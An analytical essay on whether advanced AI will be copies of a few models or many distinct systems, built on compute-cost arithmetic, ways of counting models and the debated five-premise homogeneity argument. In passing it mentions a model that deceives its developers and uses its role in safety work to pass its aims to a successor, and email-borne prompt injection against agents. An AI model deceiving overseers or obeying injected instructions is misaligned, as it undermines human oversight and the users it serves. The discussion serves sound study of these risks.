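# Will Advanced AI Be Many Copies of a Few Models or Many Distinct Systems? What Compute Costs Imply

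## What counts as one model and what counts as many

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that developers tune on data. They can then run as many copies as their hardware allows. The question is whether the AI systems that come to do much of the world's work will be copies of a few models or many distinct systems.

The answer depends a good deal on how one counts, as personal agents show. An agent is an AI system that acts for its user (browsing, sending email, buying things) as well as answering questions. Meta launched one called Muse in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, each person's Muse remembers what that person has told it and runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in the cloud that also holds the person's data. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up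 accounts within a month and a half. OpenAI sells a rival called Dots, which users can name. According to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026), each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and carries what it knows from ChatGPT into Slack and Microsoft Teams.

Each of these agents is an individual to its user. But one model, Muse Spark, powered Muse at launch, and one model, GPT-6 Astra, powered the Dots. Someone could correctly count ten million Muses if they were counting agents, or one if they were counting models.

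### How developers make, copy and run a model

The models here are language models. Given the tokens so far, which are words or pieces of words, a model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers that determine this computation are the model's weights, or parameters, and N is the number of parameters.

Training starts from random weights. The developer's software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and calculates which small change to each weight would have improved the prediction. It makes those changes and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. One such large run from scratch produces a base model. A base model continues text well but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on example conversations, tasks with checkable answers and ratings of its replies. Further training of this kind,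 which changes an existing model's weights for some purpose and usually costs much less than the original run, is called fine-tuning (the industry also says "post-training"). A lighter option is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer adds to a shared base model to specialise it.

Training a model produces a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop's drive. Copying the file costs almost nothing. Some developers publish it so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called open-weight. Others keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model.

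An instance is one running session of a model. Instances of the same model differ in their context, which is the instructions, documents and memory that each one receives. Context steers an instance's behaviour without changing the model's weights. An agent's memory can work entirely this way, so ten million people can each have their own set of memories while using the same weights. *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta's announcement of a newer model for its agent, describes memory as carrying context about the user across conversations and retrieving the details relevant to the current task.

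The word "copy" is a bit loose, because one set of weights loaded into a chip's memory can serve many sessions at once. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, the pseudonymous devrandom estimates that one Nvidia H100 chip can generate about 2,000 tokens per second with a model of 70 billion parameters. If each session needs 40 tokens per second, one chip can serve 50 sessions. Millions of instances of one model may therefore run on a much smaller number of loaded copies of its weights.

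Two rules of thumb cover the costs. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. To process one token, the computer uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2N operations. Training needs this forward pass and then a backward pass, in which the computer traces the error back through the model. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because (as an appendix to *CWM* (2025) explains) the computer has to find the effect of changing the weights and also the effect of changing each layer's inputs. That adds 4N, for a total of 6N per token. With D tokens of training data:

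- training compute ≈ 6ND
- inference compute ≈ 2N per token

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) used both estimates, and researchers still use the same factors, for example in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test suite for methods of predicting how models improve with scale. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, training takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and running the finished model takes 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰), or about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token.

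Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. For these models, N in both formulas is the number of active parameters. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion of them per token needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 40 billion parameters, although its owner still has to store and load all 600 billion.

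The other correction is for long contexts, because looking back over earlier tokens also takes computation. In the architecture that Kaplan and colleagues studied, this adds 2 × layers × context length × width to the 2N, where width is the number of values the model carries for each token. Since N is roughly 12 × layers × width², the addition is about 2N multiplied by context length / (12 × width). Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their contexts held 1,024 tokens. With a width of 8,192, the computation per token doubles once the context reaches about 98,000 tokens. An agent that keeps months of someone's email in its context can reach that length, so for such work 2N is closer to a minimum than an average.

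### A ladder of sameness

Two AI systems can resemble each other to very different degrees. Going from the most alike to the least, the rungs are roughly these:

1. Same weights, same context. Two instances receive identical text. Their answers may still differ, because systems usually choose each next token partly by chance. With the chance element turned off, the answers would be nearly or exactly the same.
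2. Same weights, different context. This is the case of two neighbours whose Muses run on Muse Spark and know different things about different lives.
3. Same base model, different fine-tuning. A developer takes one base model and makes a coding assistant and a medical assistant from it. Most of what the two know comes from the shared run, and their weights differ.
4. Different weights, same method and data. A developer does the whole large run twice, from two random starting points, and gets two base models that share a recipe and no computation.
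5. Different method. The architecture, the training data or the goals of training differ in some substantial way.
6. Different owner. Separate organisations control the two systems.

Ownership does not really belong in this sequence. Two rival companies can host the same open-weight file, so systems with different owners can have identical weights. One company can also own several base models that it trained in quite different ways. The list includes ownership because people easily go from "few models" to "few companies", and the two claims need separate evidence.

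The other rungs do nest. Every instance runs on one set of weights, every set of weights descends from one base model (with some exceptions below), and every base model came out of one recipe. The counts can therefore only shrink or stay the same on the way up from instances to recipes. If the world has five base models, it has at most five recipes for them, but it could have any number of fine-tuned versions. A catalogue of ten thousand fine-tuned models could therefore descend from a single base model.

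"Few distinct models" could thus mean few sets of weights, few base models, few recipes or few owners. Nobody expects few contexts. An argument from compute costs bears most directly on base models, because 6ND estimates the compute needed to train one. Fine-tuning normally uses far fewer tokens, so it produces a new set of weights with a small fraction of that compute. Inferring few sets of weights, or only a few ways of going wrong, from few base models therefore requires a further argument.

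A dispute under devrandom's post shows what happens when the step is skipped. In the post, devrandom argued that AI systems derived from one model should work together better than humans do, because their weights are identical and a single fine-tune can go out to all of them. A commenter objected that a million identical instances waste potential compared with a million that specialise, and that once instances specialise, their weights differ and one fine-tune no longer fits them all. Another commenter answered that specialists could still share updates within each model family. These positions are more compatible than the tone of the exchange suggests. One fine-tune works for every instance with the same weights, so each specialised group can share one, but it doesn't automatically carry over to a model with different fine-tuning. The real disagreement was over whether specialising is worth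 the trouble, which a definition can't settle.

Faults also occur at different levels, from one agent's context to the weights that many agents share. If someone hides a malicious instruction in an email, it enters only the context of the agent that reads the email, even if ten million others are running. But if that agent obeys because of a weakness in its weights, every agent with those weights has the same weakness, and the attacker can try the same attack on them by sending more emails. Decisions to shut down or replace the agents are made at another level, by their owner. If thousands of people have downloaded the weights, no single owner can make that decision for all of them.

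The ladder describes how systems came about and what they physically share, but how similarly they behave has to be measured separately. Two base models made from the same recipe have different weights, and they may or may not make the same mistakes. Two instances with the same weights may behave quite differently if one is instructed to argue for a claim and the other to argue against it.

### Cases that strain the ladder

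DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a general model called V3 and a reasoning model called R1, which it made by training V3 further. To users, these were two products that behaved differently. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts them as one, because it counts new training runs and leaves out post-trained variants, though it notes that some policy frameworks may count each variant. On the ladder, they are one base model and two sets of weights. Both counts are correct, but a regulator who wants to know how many large training runs took place needs the first, while a hospital that wants to know whether its second opinion comes from a different system needs the second.

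Distilled models are harder to count. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may be smaller, have a different architecture and have gone through a large training run of its own, in which case it counts as a new base model by every test of weights and computation. But part of its data came from the teacher, so the two are less independent than two models that learned from separate text. A student can also have more than one teacher, so the rule that each set of weights has one ancestor doesn't always hold. For example, a commenter on devrandom's post describes fine-tuning a model separately for two tasks and then training a third model to imitate whichever of the two suits each example. It is probably sensible to count the student as distinct in weights and also record that it shares a source of data with its teacher.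 How much of the teacher's judgement the student picks up from that data is an empirical question.

Meta plans to offer Muse Wonder to paying Muse subscribers first and later to use it to develop specialised models for everyone on the service. If Meta does that by distillation, subscribers and free users will have agents with different weights, but the free users' agents will have been trained on the outputs of the subscribers' model.

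A similar but vaguer problem arises when a model helps to build its successor, because the help can take different forms. If the old model only wrote some of the training software, it is hard to see why much of its character would end up in the new weights. If it wrote a large part of the training text, the case is close to distillation. In between, the old model might have graded the new one's answers during fine-tuning, so that the new one learned to produce whatever the old one scored highly. All three successors are new base models if the developer started again from random weights, but they differ in how much of the data and grading came from the same source, which cannot be seen from the number of models alone.

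The count also depends on the period it covers, because companies replace their models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the first model of the Muse family in April 2026, and Muse Wonder followed in October. A company that moves all its users to each new model at once has one model in use on any given day but several over a year. Names are a poor guide to the count, since a new version number may mark a new base model or further fine-tuning of the old one.

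A single product can also run on several models. OpenAI's Dots first ran only on GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that sends different tasks to different models. Tasks began to run on GPT-6.1 Terra, which needs less computing power, and OpenAI has since released two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. OpenAI made the change to reduce costs, and it puts Sol at about one-seventh the cost of GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks. One person's Dot may now use one set of weights to book a class and another to plan a project, while its name, memory and on-screen character stay the same. Counting products would therefore undercount the models in use.

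A mixture-of-experts model counts as one model even though it sends tokens down different paths, because its developer normally trains the paths together in one run and none of them works alone. A system whose router chooses among separately usable models contains several models, even when they share a base.

Muse raises a similar problem. A second agent, which Meta calls the Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine as each Muse, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it. For a software engineer who wants to know whether one can tamper with the other, these are two agents. They are two models only if they run on different weights, and Meta's launch release names a model only for Muse.

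There may be no single right count in such cases. A commenter on devrandom's post compared the question to asking how many computers are inside your computer. For most purposes the answer is one, and the separate pieces of silicon matter only when the subject is performance or security. Likewise, the right level at which to count models depends on the purpose of the count.

### Weighting the count by use

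A plain count has another defect, which is that it treats a model with a billion users and a model with forty users as equals. The usual remedy is an effective number. Write s₁, s₂ and so on for each model's share of all use. Then

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Suppose four models have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of use. The squares of these shares sum to 0.30 (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), and 1 / 0.30 is about 3.3, so use is as concentrated as it would be among 3.3 equally popular models. Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity, and economists use its reciprocal to measure market concentration.

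The sum of squares is the chance that two pieces of work, picked at random, came from the same model. Here that chance is 30 percent. With ten equally used models, it would be 10 percent, and the effective number would be ten.

The formula doesn't include the number of instances. If every model in the example ran a thousand times as many copies, the shares and the effective number of 3.3 would stay the same. Small models also have little effect on the result. If one model had 90 percent of use and a hundred others had 0.1 percent each, a plain count would give 101 models, but the effective number would be 1.23.

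The choice of rung does change the result. Suppose that the models with 40 and 20 percent in the first example are two fine-tunings of one base model. Counted by base model, the shares become 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the effective number falls to about 2.2. If the company behind that base model also owns the model with 10 percent, the shares by owner are 70 and 30 percent, and the effective number of owners is about 1.7. The effective number is therefore 3.3, 2.2 or 1.7, depending on whether we count individual models, base models or owners, and any of these figures is of little use without its unit.

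Measuring "use" also requires choosing a unit. If a product sends 80 percent of its tasks to a small model and 20 percent to a large one that spends ten times as many tokens on each task, the large model accounts for about 71 percent of the tokens. Tokens are the natural unit for questions about computing costs. For questions about shared mistakes, it makes more sense to count decisions, perhaps with extra weight for those that are hard to undo.

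The formula also treats any two models as either identical or wholly different. It counts two companies' models as two even if they fail on the same questions. Estimating the risk of shared error therefore requires an effective number of models, calculated from the correlation between their mistakes.

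## The argument that costly training leaves few distinct models

The idea of a workforce made of copies is older than today's language models. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) worked out what might follow if engineers could scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. Such an emulated mind, which Hanson calls an em, has the skills and habits of the original person. Copying it onto spare hardware produces a second em that starts with the same memories and then has its own experiences.

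Employers in this world would train one em for a job and copy it a million times. They would want varied trainees but nearly uniform workers, because they could try out many trainees and copy only the best. All the copies of one person form a clan, and Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. That figure is approximate. In a recorded talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson speaks of "the few hundred most productive humans", and Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, gives a few hundred to perhaps a thousand originals, with billions or even trillions of copies in each clan.

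The cost of making an original matters less here than one might expect, because there are billions of human brains to scan. Clans grow large because a copy of a brilliant engineer needs about the same hardware as a copy of a mediocre one, and in a competitive market hardly anyone would pay to run the mediocre one. Few originals would be in use even if new ones were free, provided the same few were best at most jobs. According to Reason, Hanson thinks up to a thousand originals would supply all the variety such an economy needs.

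In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes what looks like the opposite of a world with few distinct models. He presents advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform a task, such as translating, designing, or developing new services. Drexler holds that diverse services call for diverse capabilities, and that developers do best to build broad capabilities by combining well-focused ones.

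Yet the two pictures conflict less than they seem to, because Hanson counts originals while Drexler counts services. Drexler deliberately separates what a service does from how engineers implement it. A thousand services could run on a thousand models, or on one model with a thousand sets of instructions. Drexler also argues that pooling the experience of many deployed systems, as makers of self-driving vehicles can, speeds up development and spreads its cost, which is a reason to run many services on one model.

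### Five premises

Since 2020, AI safety researchers have debated an argument that goes from compute costs to likeness among AI systems. Its conclusion is that the advanced systems in use at any one time will mostly resemble each other, above all in their alignment, which means how far a system really tries to do what the people it works for want. It has five premises:

1. Training an advanced system takes far more compute than running it. A developer that has trained one can therefore afford to run many copies, and will make new products mostly by fine-tuning it.
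2. Most other organisations will find it far cheaper to buy or license that system than to train a rival.
3. Those that do train a rival, such as a government that won't depend on another country's AI, will copy the method that worked, because a failed run would cost so much.
4. Each generation passes its properties on to the next, because developers build new systems with the help of existing ones, or at least with the same techniques.
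5. Less careful developers will eventually be able to afford something equal to the first advanced system, but by then the leading systems will be so far ahead that the latecomers' models hardly matter.

Only reuse and licensing (premises 1 and 2) reduce the number of base models, and both come down to comparing a fixed cost with a saving. Suppose that a separate model would cost T to train and would save its owner an amount s on every million tokens, compared with using the existing model. If the owner expects to run Q million tokens before the new model goes out of date, training it pays only when

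s × Q > T

A developer might save by training a small specialised model that does one job with less computation, and a customer might save by no longer paying the seller's profit margin. If T is $1 billion and s is $2 per million tokens, for example, the owner would have to run 500 trillion tokens to break even. A hospital or a law firm will never run close to that many, so it will license a model instead.

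But the inequality also shows that low running costs aren't enough to establish the premise. The cost of a second training run must be large compared with what the run would save, and the saving grows with use. With millions of AI workers, Q would be very large, so the success of the first model makes a second one easier to pay for. The seller can respond by cutting its price, which reduces s. A customer might still want its own model for reasons the price doesn't reflect, such as fear of being cut off.

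The copying of methods (premise 3) matters where licensing fails and organisations train their own base models. These models have different weights, and there can be as many of them as there are organisations willing to pay, but copying makes them similar. Copying a proven method is less risky, so a country about to spend one percent of its national income on a single training run is unlikely to choose an untried architecture if its rival has just shown that another one works.

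This requires the rival's method to leak, which it probably will. An employee who changes jobs can explain the general idea to new colleagues, whereas stealing the weights means getting a very large file past the company's security. OpenAI, for example, published a paper on its GPT-3 language model in 2020 but didn't release the weights. A volunteer group called EleutherAI set out to reproduce the model from the paper and released smaller models of the same kind within a year.

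The reasoning from risk has a weakness, because the caution applies only to the enormous final run. Developers first test changes in small runs, where a failure costs little, so a rival could move far from the original recipe in small, tested steps.

Inheritance (premise 4) makes new systems resemble earlier ones. This can happen because an existing system does some of the safety work on its successor, because people reuse techniques they know, or because the new system starts from the old one's weights. Any of these could pass on faults as easily as strengths. A system that had learned to deceive its developers might even use its role in the safety work to give its successor the same aims.

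The lag of late entrants (premise 5) affects how much each model counts, which is why the effective number in the previous section weights models by use. It doesn't lower the number of models, which could be in the hundreds by the time late entrants arrive. How much a model counts also depends on the risk in question, since a model two years behind the best may win almost no customers and still be good enough to help someone write malware.

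### From similar systems to similar values

The premises so far imply a few widely used base models, plus some rivals built in much the same way. Concluding that these systems would have similar values also requires assuming that the training method largely determines what a system tries to do.

Defenders of the argument accept this assumption. If two developers use essentially the same data, architecture and training process, defenders expect the two models to be aligned to about the same degree, with small details making little difference. If training fails, they think it would tend to produce a simpler stand-in for the intended goal, and that the same process would favour the same stand-in each time. Critics suspect that failed training would produce more or less random goals, so two models trained the same way could both be misaligned but have quite different goals, and the cost of compute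 can't settle which view is right.

Rivals would also have to copy the safety training, and one in a hurry could leave out any part that doesn't improve performance on everyday tasks. Defenders reply that nearly everyone who pays for an AI system wants it to do what they ask, so alignment is part of what makes the product worth copying. This is fairly convincing for ordinary reliability, which customers notice, but much less so for behaviour that would only show up in rare or extreme situations. Rivals can also only copy what appears to work, so if the first system merely looks aligned, they will reproduce the flaw.

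Equally aligned systems can also have different values. Two governments could each train a system that does exactly what its own officials want. Both systems would be equally aligned with their owners, but they would take opposite sides if the governments went to war with each other.

### Alike in what respect?

One of the early objections was that the whole debate treats "homogeneous" as a single property when it should always come with a respect: homogeneous in algorithms, in data, in values. The critic who raised it expected AI systems to share algorithms and to differ in the data used for fine-tuning. Reuse, licensing and copying all support the shared algorithms. They don't show that a medical model and a trading model will be fine-tuned alike, and if alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning, shared algorithms won't guarantee it. (Whether fine-tuning really changes a model's values is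 a separate dispute.)

The same critic still expected most systems to be similarly aligned, because people will work to make them so. The conclusion could therefore be true even if the argument from compute costs fails, but it would then depend on continued human effort, which can slacken at one company and not another.

The critic also compared AI models to people. The first human brains took an enormous amount of evolution to produce, and since then parents have produced new ones by recombining an existing design with small changes. Nobody has a competing design, and families and schools pass on habits. Most of the argument's premises therefore have a counterpart in the human case, and humans are very alike in structure, but they still disagree about values, fail to reach bargains and fight. Even exact copies of a model can have incompatible goals if each is trying to get the last ticket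 for its own user.

The comparison is limited because no two people share a brain in the way that two instances share weights. Defenders of the argument expect AI systems to be much more alike than humans are, and instances of one model surely are in their structure. Still, the comparison shows that agents can be built alike and aim for different outcomes.

Another objection, from a commenter, is that there will be many models because someone will train a second advanced system from scratch, however expensive that is, once everyone has seen the first one work. The commenter expected the same learning algorithms to be used everywhere but the trained models to differ, partly because fine-tuning might change a model enough to make it more or less a different one.

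This seems right, because a successful run shows competitors that the money won't be wasted and investors that there is something to win. But premise 3 already allows for repeat runs, since it is about the organisations that train their own models. Repeat runs weaken only the conclusion that there will be very few sets of weights. They may even support the conclusion that systems will be similar, because they happen where there is a proven method to follow. How much the objection matters depends on how many repeats there are and on whether two runs of the same method produce models that think alike.

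### The comparison with rival air forces

Military aircraft are the best-known analogy for why designs might be similar. There are many ways to build a flying machine, including balloons, airships, helicopters and jets, but opposing air forces have usually flown similar aircraft. In the First World War, most fighters were biplanes with cloth stretched over a light frame. By the middle of the Second, the main fighters were metal monoplanes with far more powerful engines. The differences between a Spitfire, a Messerschmitt 109 and a Zero would have mattered a great deal to a pilot, but they were tiny compared with the range of possible flying machines.

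The proposed explanation is competition. Two very different designs rarely perform almost equally well in a fight, and if one is clearly worse, its owners notice and retire it. By the same reasoning, rival AI developers would end up with much the same architecture and training, though one model might have 50% more parameters or be trained on more text in its developer's language.

How much similarity the analogy predicts depends on the comparison class. Fighter planes of one period look alike, but vehicles as a whole include bicycles and container ships, and a world of specialised AI services might be closer to that broader class. A defender of the analogy can reply that rivals compete in every category. The major powers of the Second World War each had fighters, trucks and battleships, and the fighters on each side resembled those on the other. Each side could then have a wide variety of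 systems, each very similar to its counterpart on the other side.

The Manhattan Project is a partial counterexample. Its scientists weren't sure which kind of atomic bomb would work, so they developed two, a fairly simple gun-type weapon and a more complicated implosion weapon. Both worked, and the United States used both. When the stakes are high and nobody has yet proved a method, a rich organisation may pay for two approaches in case one fails. This applies more to the first developer than to followers, who can copy a method that has already worked.

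The analogy supports premise 3 but little else. Each country had to pay for every aircraft it built, so the analogy has no equivalent to copying a model's weights for almost nothing. Spitfires and Messerschmitts also fought each other despite their similar designs, which shows that similar design does not imply shared aims.

### Models, owners and instances

The debate about whether there will be few or many models overlaps with an older one about how power will be distributed among AIs. At one extreme, a single AI controls everything. In the middle is an oligopoly, where a small number of AIs of roughly comparable strength compete and cooperate. At the other extreme is a fully dispersed population, with too many AIs for anyone to work out each one's strategy against every other, so analysts would have to study them with the tools of economics and evolution.

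The likely outcome depends heavily on the size of the leader's head start. To gain a permanent lead, an AI would have to double its capabilities in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. If training a successor takes three to six months and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader gets one or two rounds of improvement before the rival begins doing the same. Weaker rivals could also combine against a leader that would beat any one of them alone. Both points favour an oligopoly, though the first would be much weaker if a system could improve itself quickly without a new training run.

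This range describes centres of power and doesn't determine the number of models, since rivals can share one model and a single owner can have several. Even a fully dispersed population of AIs could descend from a few originals, much as Hanson's trillions of ems might descend from a thousand people.

The number of instances is a third quantity, and it depends mostly on hardware. The 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so an instance that produces 40 tokens per second uses about 5.6 × 10¹² FLOP per second. Hardware that delivers 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second can therefore run a million instances, ignoring the extra compute needed for long contexts. The owner can run them all from one set of weights or divide them among fifty models of the same size. Using fifty models reduces the total only because training the other forty-nine takes hardware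 that could have been running instances.

### What would test each premise

Checking whether running a model is cheap enough to favour reuse (premise 1) requires knowing how developers divide their compute between training and running, how much fine-tuning costs, and how much a purpose-built model saves compared with a general one. The low cost of running one copy is not enough to establish the premise.

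One way to test the licensing premise is to compare the full cost of developing a frontier model, including failed experiments and staff, with the budgets of the companies and governments that might want one. The number of organisations that have already trained such models is more direct evidence, as long as the count excludes those that only fine-tuned someone else's model.

Researchers can test whether developers copy each other's methods by comparing their architectures, data and post-training. They can also compare how the resulting models behave, especially whether they make the same mistakes on the same questions. If the methods were similar but the errors were unrelated, that would support the premise that developers copy methods, but the world would still have a useful variety of models.

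Researchers could test inheritance by giving a model an unusual preference or fault, using that model to train or grade a successor, and checking whether the successor has the same trait. They would have to test successors that start from the old model's weights separately from those that start from random weights.

Assessing the premise about late entrants requires measuring how far followers trail the leaders, in months and in capability, and whether the gap is growing. It also requires judging how capable a model must be to cause serious harm, since a follower can pass that point while remaining far behind.

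Whether models that share a base or a similar training recipe also have similar values needs to be tested separately. Researchers would have to compare models fine-tuned differently from the same base, and models trained in separate runs with similar recipes, in situations where obeying the user, pleasing the grader and pursuing some other goal lead to different actions. In ordinary use, these goals often lead to the same action, so two models with quite different values could appear to have the same ones.

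## How compute divides between training a model and running copies of it

The argument from compute costs begins with the claim that anyone who can afford to train an advanced model can afford to run a great many copies of it. The number of copies depends on the ratio of the training cost to the cost of running one copy, and published estimates range from thousands to billions.

One early estimate used figures for the human brain. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, imagined that an AI able to do more or less any intellectual task a remote worker can do would arrive around 2036. Nobody knew what such a system would need, so Karnofsky took rough figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that used biological quantities as anchors. The system would take about 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. Dividing one by the other gives

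10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years

The compute that trained the system could therefore run roughly 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky compared this to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The calculation assumed that running each copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate, but Karnofsky noted that the central assumptions would have given even more copies.

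The result is in copy-years, so the number of copies that can run at once depends on how fast the hardware is. If the developer's chips took a year to train the system, they could run about 300 million copies at once, or over a billion if they were four times as fast and took only three months.

### The same sum for a language model

With a language model there is no need to guess at the brain, because the two rules of thumb given earlier are enough: 6ND for training on D tokens, and 2N for each token afterwards. The training compute would therefore pay for

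6ND / 2N = 3D tokens

A model with ten times the parameters takes ten times as much compute to train on the same data and ten times as much to run. The number of tokens a model can generate with the compute used to train it therefore doesn't depend on its size.

Suppose that D is 20 trillion and that each copy writes 50 tokens per second without a break. The compute used for training is enough to generate 60 trillion tokens. One copy writes about 1.6 billion tokens a year, so this is enough to run about 38,000 copies for a year. If training took three months, the same chips can run about 150,000 copies at once.

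That is about 8,000 times fewer copy-years than in Karnofsky's estimate. A developer would have to train a model on about 170 quadrillion tokens to match that estimate at this speed. The biological figures implied far more training compute, relative to the compute needed to run the system, than language models have had.

*Counting AGIs* compares several ways of estimating how many AI systems with the abilities of a human professional could run at first, and one of them is a version of this calculation. It finds that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took as much compute as generating about 900 billion tokens, three times the roughly 300 billion the model learned from. Its authors thought it odd that the estimated population was the same for any size of training run, and they liked this method least because they saw no reason for the ratio to stay fixed.

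It doesn't stay fixed, because developers usually train larger models on more data. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* made this point against the idea that size simply cancels. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose estimates *Counting AGIs* also discusses, assumed that each new GPT would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the last. On that assumption the number of copies also rises tenfold each time, from 300,000 for GPT-4 to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. (Davidson's copies wrote about ten words per second.)

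The 3D figure also helps show when a second model is worth training. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that OpenAI was generating about 19 trillion tokens a day. If its main model was trained on 20 trillion tokens, running it at that rate for a little over three days would use as much compute as the main training run.

Suppose a second model of about the same size, trained with about the same amount of computation, could do part of the work with 10 percent less computation. The savings would equal the computation used in its training run after 30D tokens, or 600 trillion. A company that processed 19 trillion suitable tokens a day would reach that point in about a month, but a customer with a thousandth of that use would need 86 years. Developing a model also takes experiments, failed runs and staff, so the true break-even point is later for both.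 Still, the main training run takes far more computation than running one copy and much less than running all of them. This supports the premise that ordinary customers will license a model, but it is a much weaker reason for the largest companies to have only one.

### What the sum leaves out

The figure of 150,000 copies could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

The 6ND estimate omits the compute used for reinforcement learning if D includes only the text from the original run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Much of the compute goes on generating the attempts. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a report that the company xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on the initial training. Doubling the training compute in this way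 doubles the copy-years to about 76,000. The number of copies that can run at once doubles only if the developer used twice as many chips. If the developer used the same chips for twice as long, it can still run only 150,000 copies at once.

Processing input also takes compute. Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, and agents read a lot. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, replayed real sessions of coding agents and measured how many agents each computer system could serve at an acceptable speed. The average request contained about 27,000 tokens of input, while the output was often only a few hundred.

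Most of that input repeats text from earlier in the session. The system can store the results of processing this text, so it only has to process what is new. Even so, if an agent reads four new tokens for each one it writes, the number of copies falls from 150,000 to 30,000.

The number of copies also depends on how much of a chip's capacity is in use. To write a token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights and the stored context from memory, and its arithmetic units often sit idle in the meantime. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's chips used only 5 to 30 percent of their arithmetic capacity when running models. If chips reached 40 percent in training and 10 percent when running the model, the number of copies would be a quarter of what it would be if the two rates were equal. But developers can run a finished model with less precise numbers, which lets a chip do more operations per second,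 and Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI did this.

These details can matter more than the FLOP count. NVIDIA reports that in the Artificial Analysis benchmark, each of its newer GB300 chips served 57.5 agents at once, against 1.4 for each of its older H200 chips, with both running DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those rates, 24,000 H200s would run about 34,000 agents, and 24,000 GB300s would run about 1.4 million. Some of the gap may come from tuning, since NVIDIA configured the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 system and thought it might perform better with more tuning.

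### Where "millions of instances" comes from

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that the resources used to train a powerful AI model could run "millions of instances" of it. Each would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei had published the same estimate in 2024 and ties it to the size of computing clusters expected around 2027. (The essay also asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses, but that is an analogy and not a calculation.)

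Going from 150,000 copies to even one million takes about seven times as much hardware, or hardware seven times as efficient. The estimate by devrandom reaches that scale with the cluster of about 24,000 H100 chips on which Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. At the speeds devrandom assumed, the cluster could generate 48 million tokens per second, enough for 1.2 million sessions.

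The model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training compute could generate three times as many tokens (3D), or 45 trillion. The cluster would generate those in eleven days, so it could also have trained the model in about eleven days at the same efficiency. Meta was also training a model with 400 billion parameters. A developer can run many more copies at once if it runs a fairly small model on a cluster built for a big one.

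The number of copies running is also easy to confuse with the number of people whose work they could do. Epoch AI estimates that a person thinks at about 380 words per minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Running day and night, the 150,000 copies would write about 650 billion tokens a day, roughly what 2.7 million people think in a working day. However, a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. In software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. On that basis, the same copies would do the daily work of only 80,000 to 800,000 people.

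Epoch AI combined the two measures to estimate that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" in 2025, on tasks that its models could do. The 90 percent interval ran from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the same compute by an estimate of what a human brain uses gave only about 100,000.

More hardware probably explains Amodei's figure. Converting to human workers doesn't fully explain it, since Amodei's instances are already much faster than people. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a summary of its recent reports, AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on frontier models. A company with a tenth of that memory could run roughly 3 to 17 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6 percent of its compute to run about a million copies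 at 50 times human thinking speed, though it assumes large efficiency gains first.

Millions of copies is a reasonable estimate for a large company around 2027. Amodei suggests that different groups of copies might be fine-tuned for particular tasks, which would mean one base model and several sets of weights.

### Spending more compute on each answer

All these estimates would change if advanced models needed much more compute for each task. A developer can often improve a model's results without further training by letting it reason at length before it answers, or by having it make many attempts and choosing the best. Ord points out that if a system reaches a given level of ability by using 100 times as much compute per task, the same chips can work on only 1 percent as many tasks at once, so the 150,000 copies would become 1,500. Ord adds that the same number of copies working 100 times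 more slowly would do the same amount of work per day. The first AI systems to match human workers might even cost more than the workers.

The split between training and running costs also affects the number of distinct models. Ord observes that AI companies have had costs like those of software companies, with expensive development and little extra cost for each new customer. That favours low prices, many customers and few firms. If most of the cost moves to running the model, there may be more room for smaller firms.

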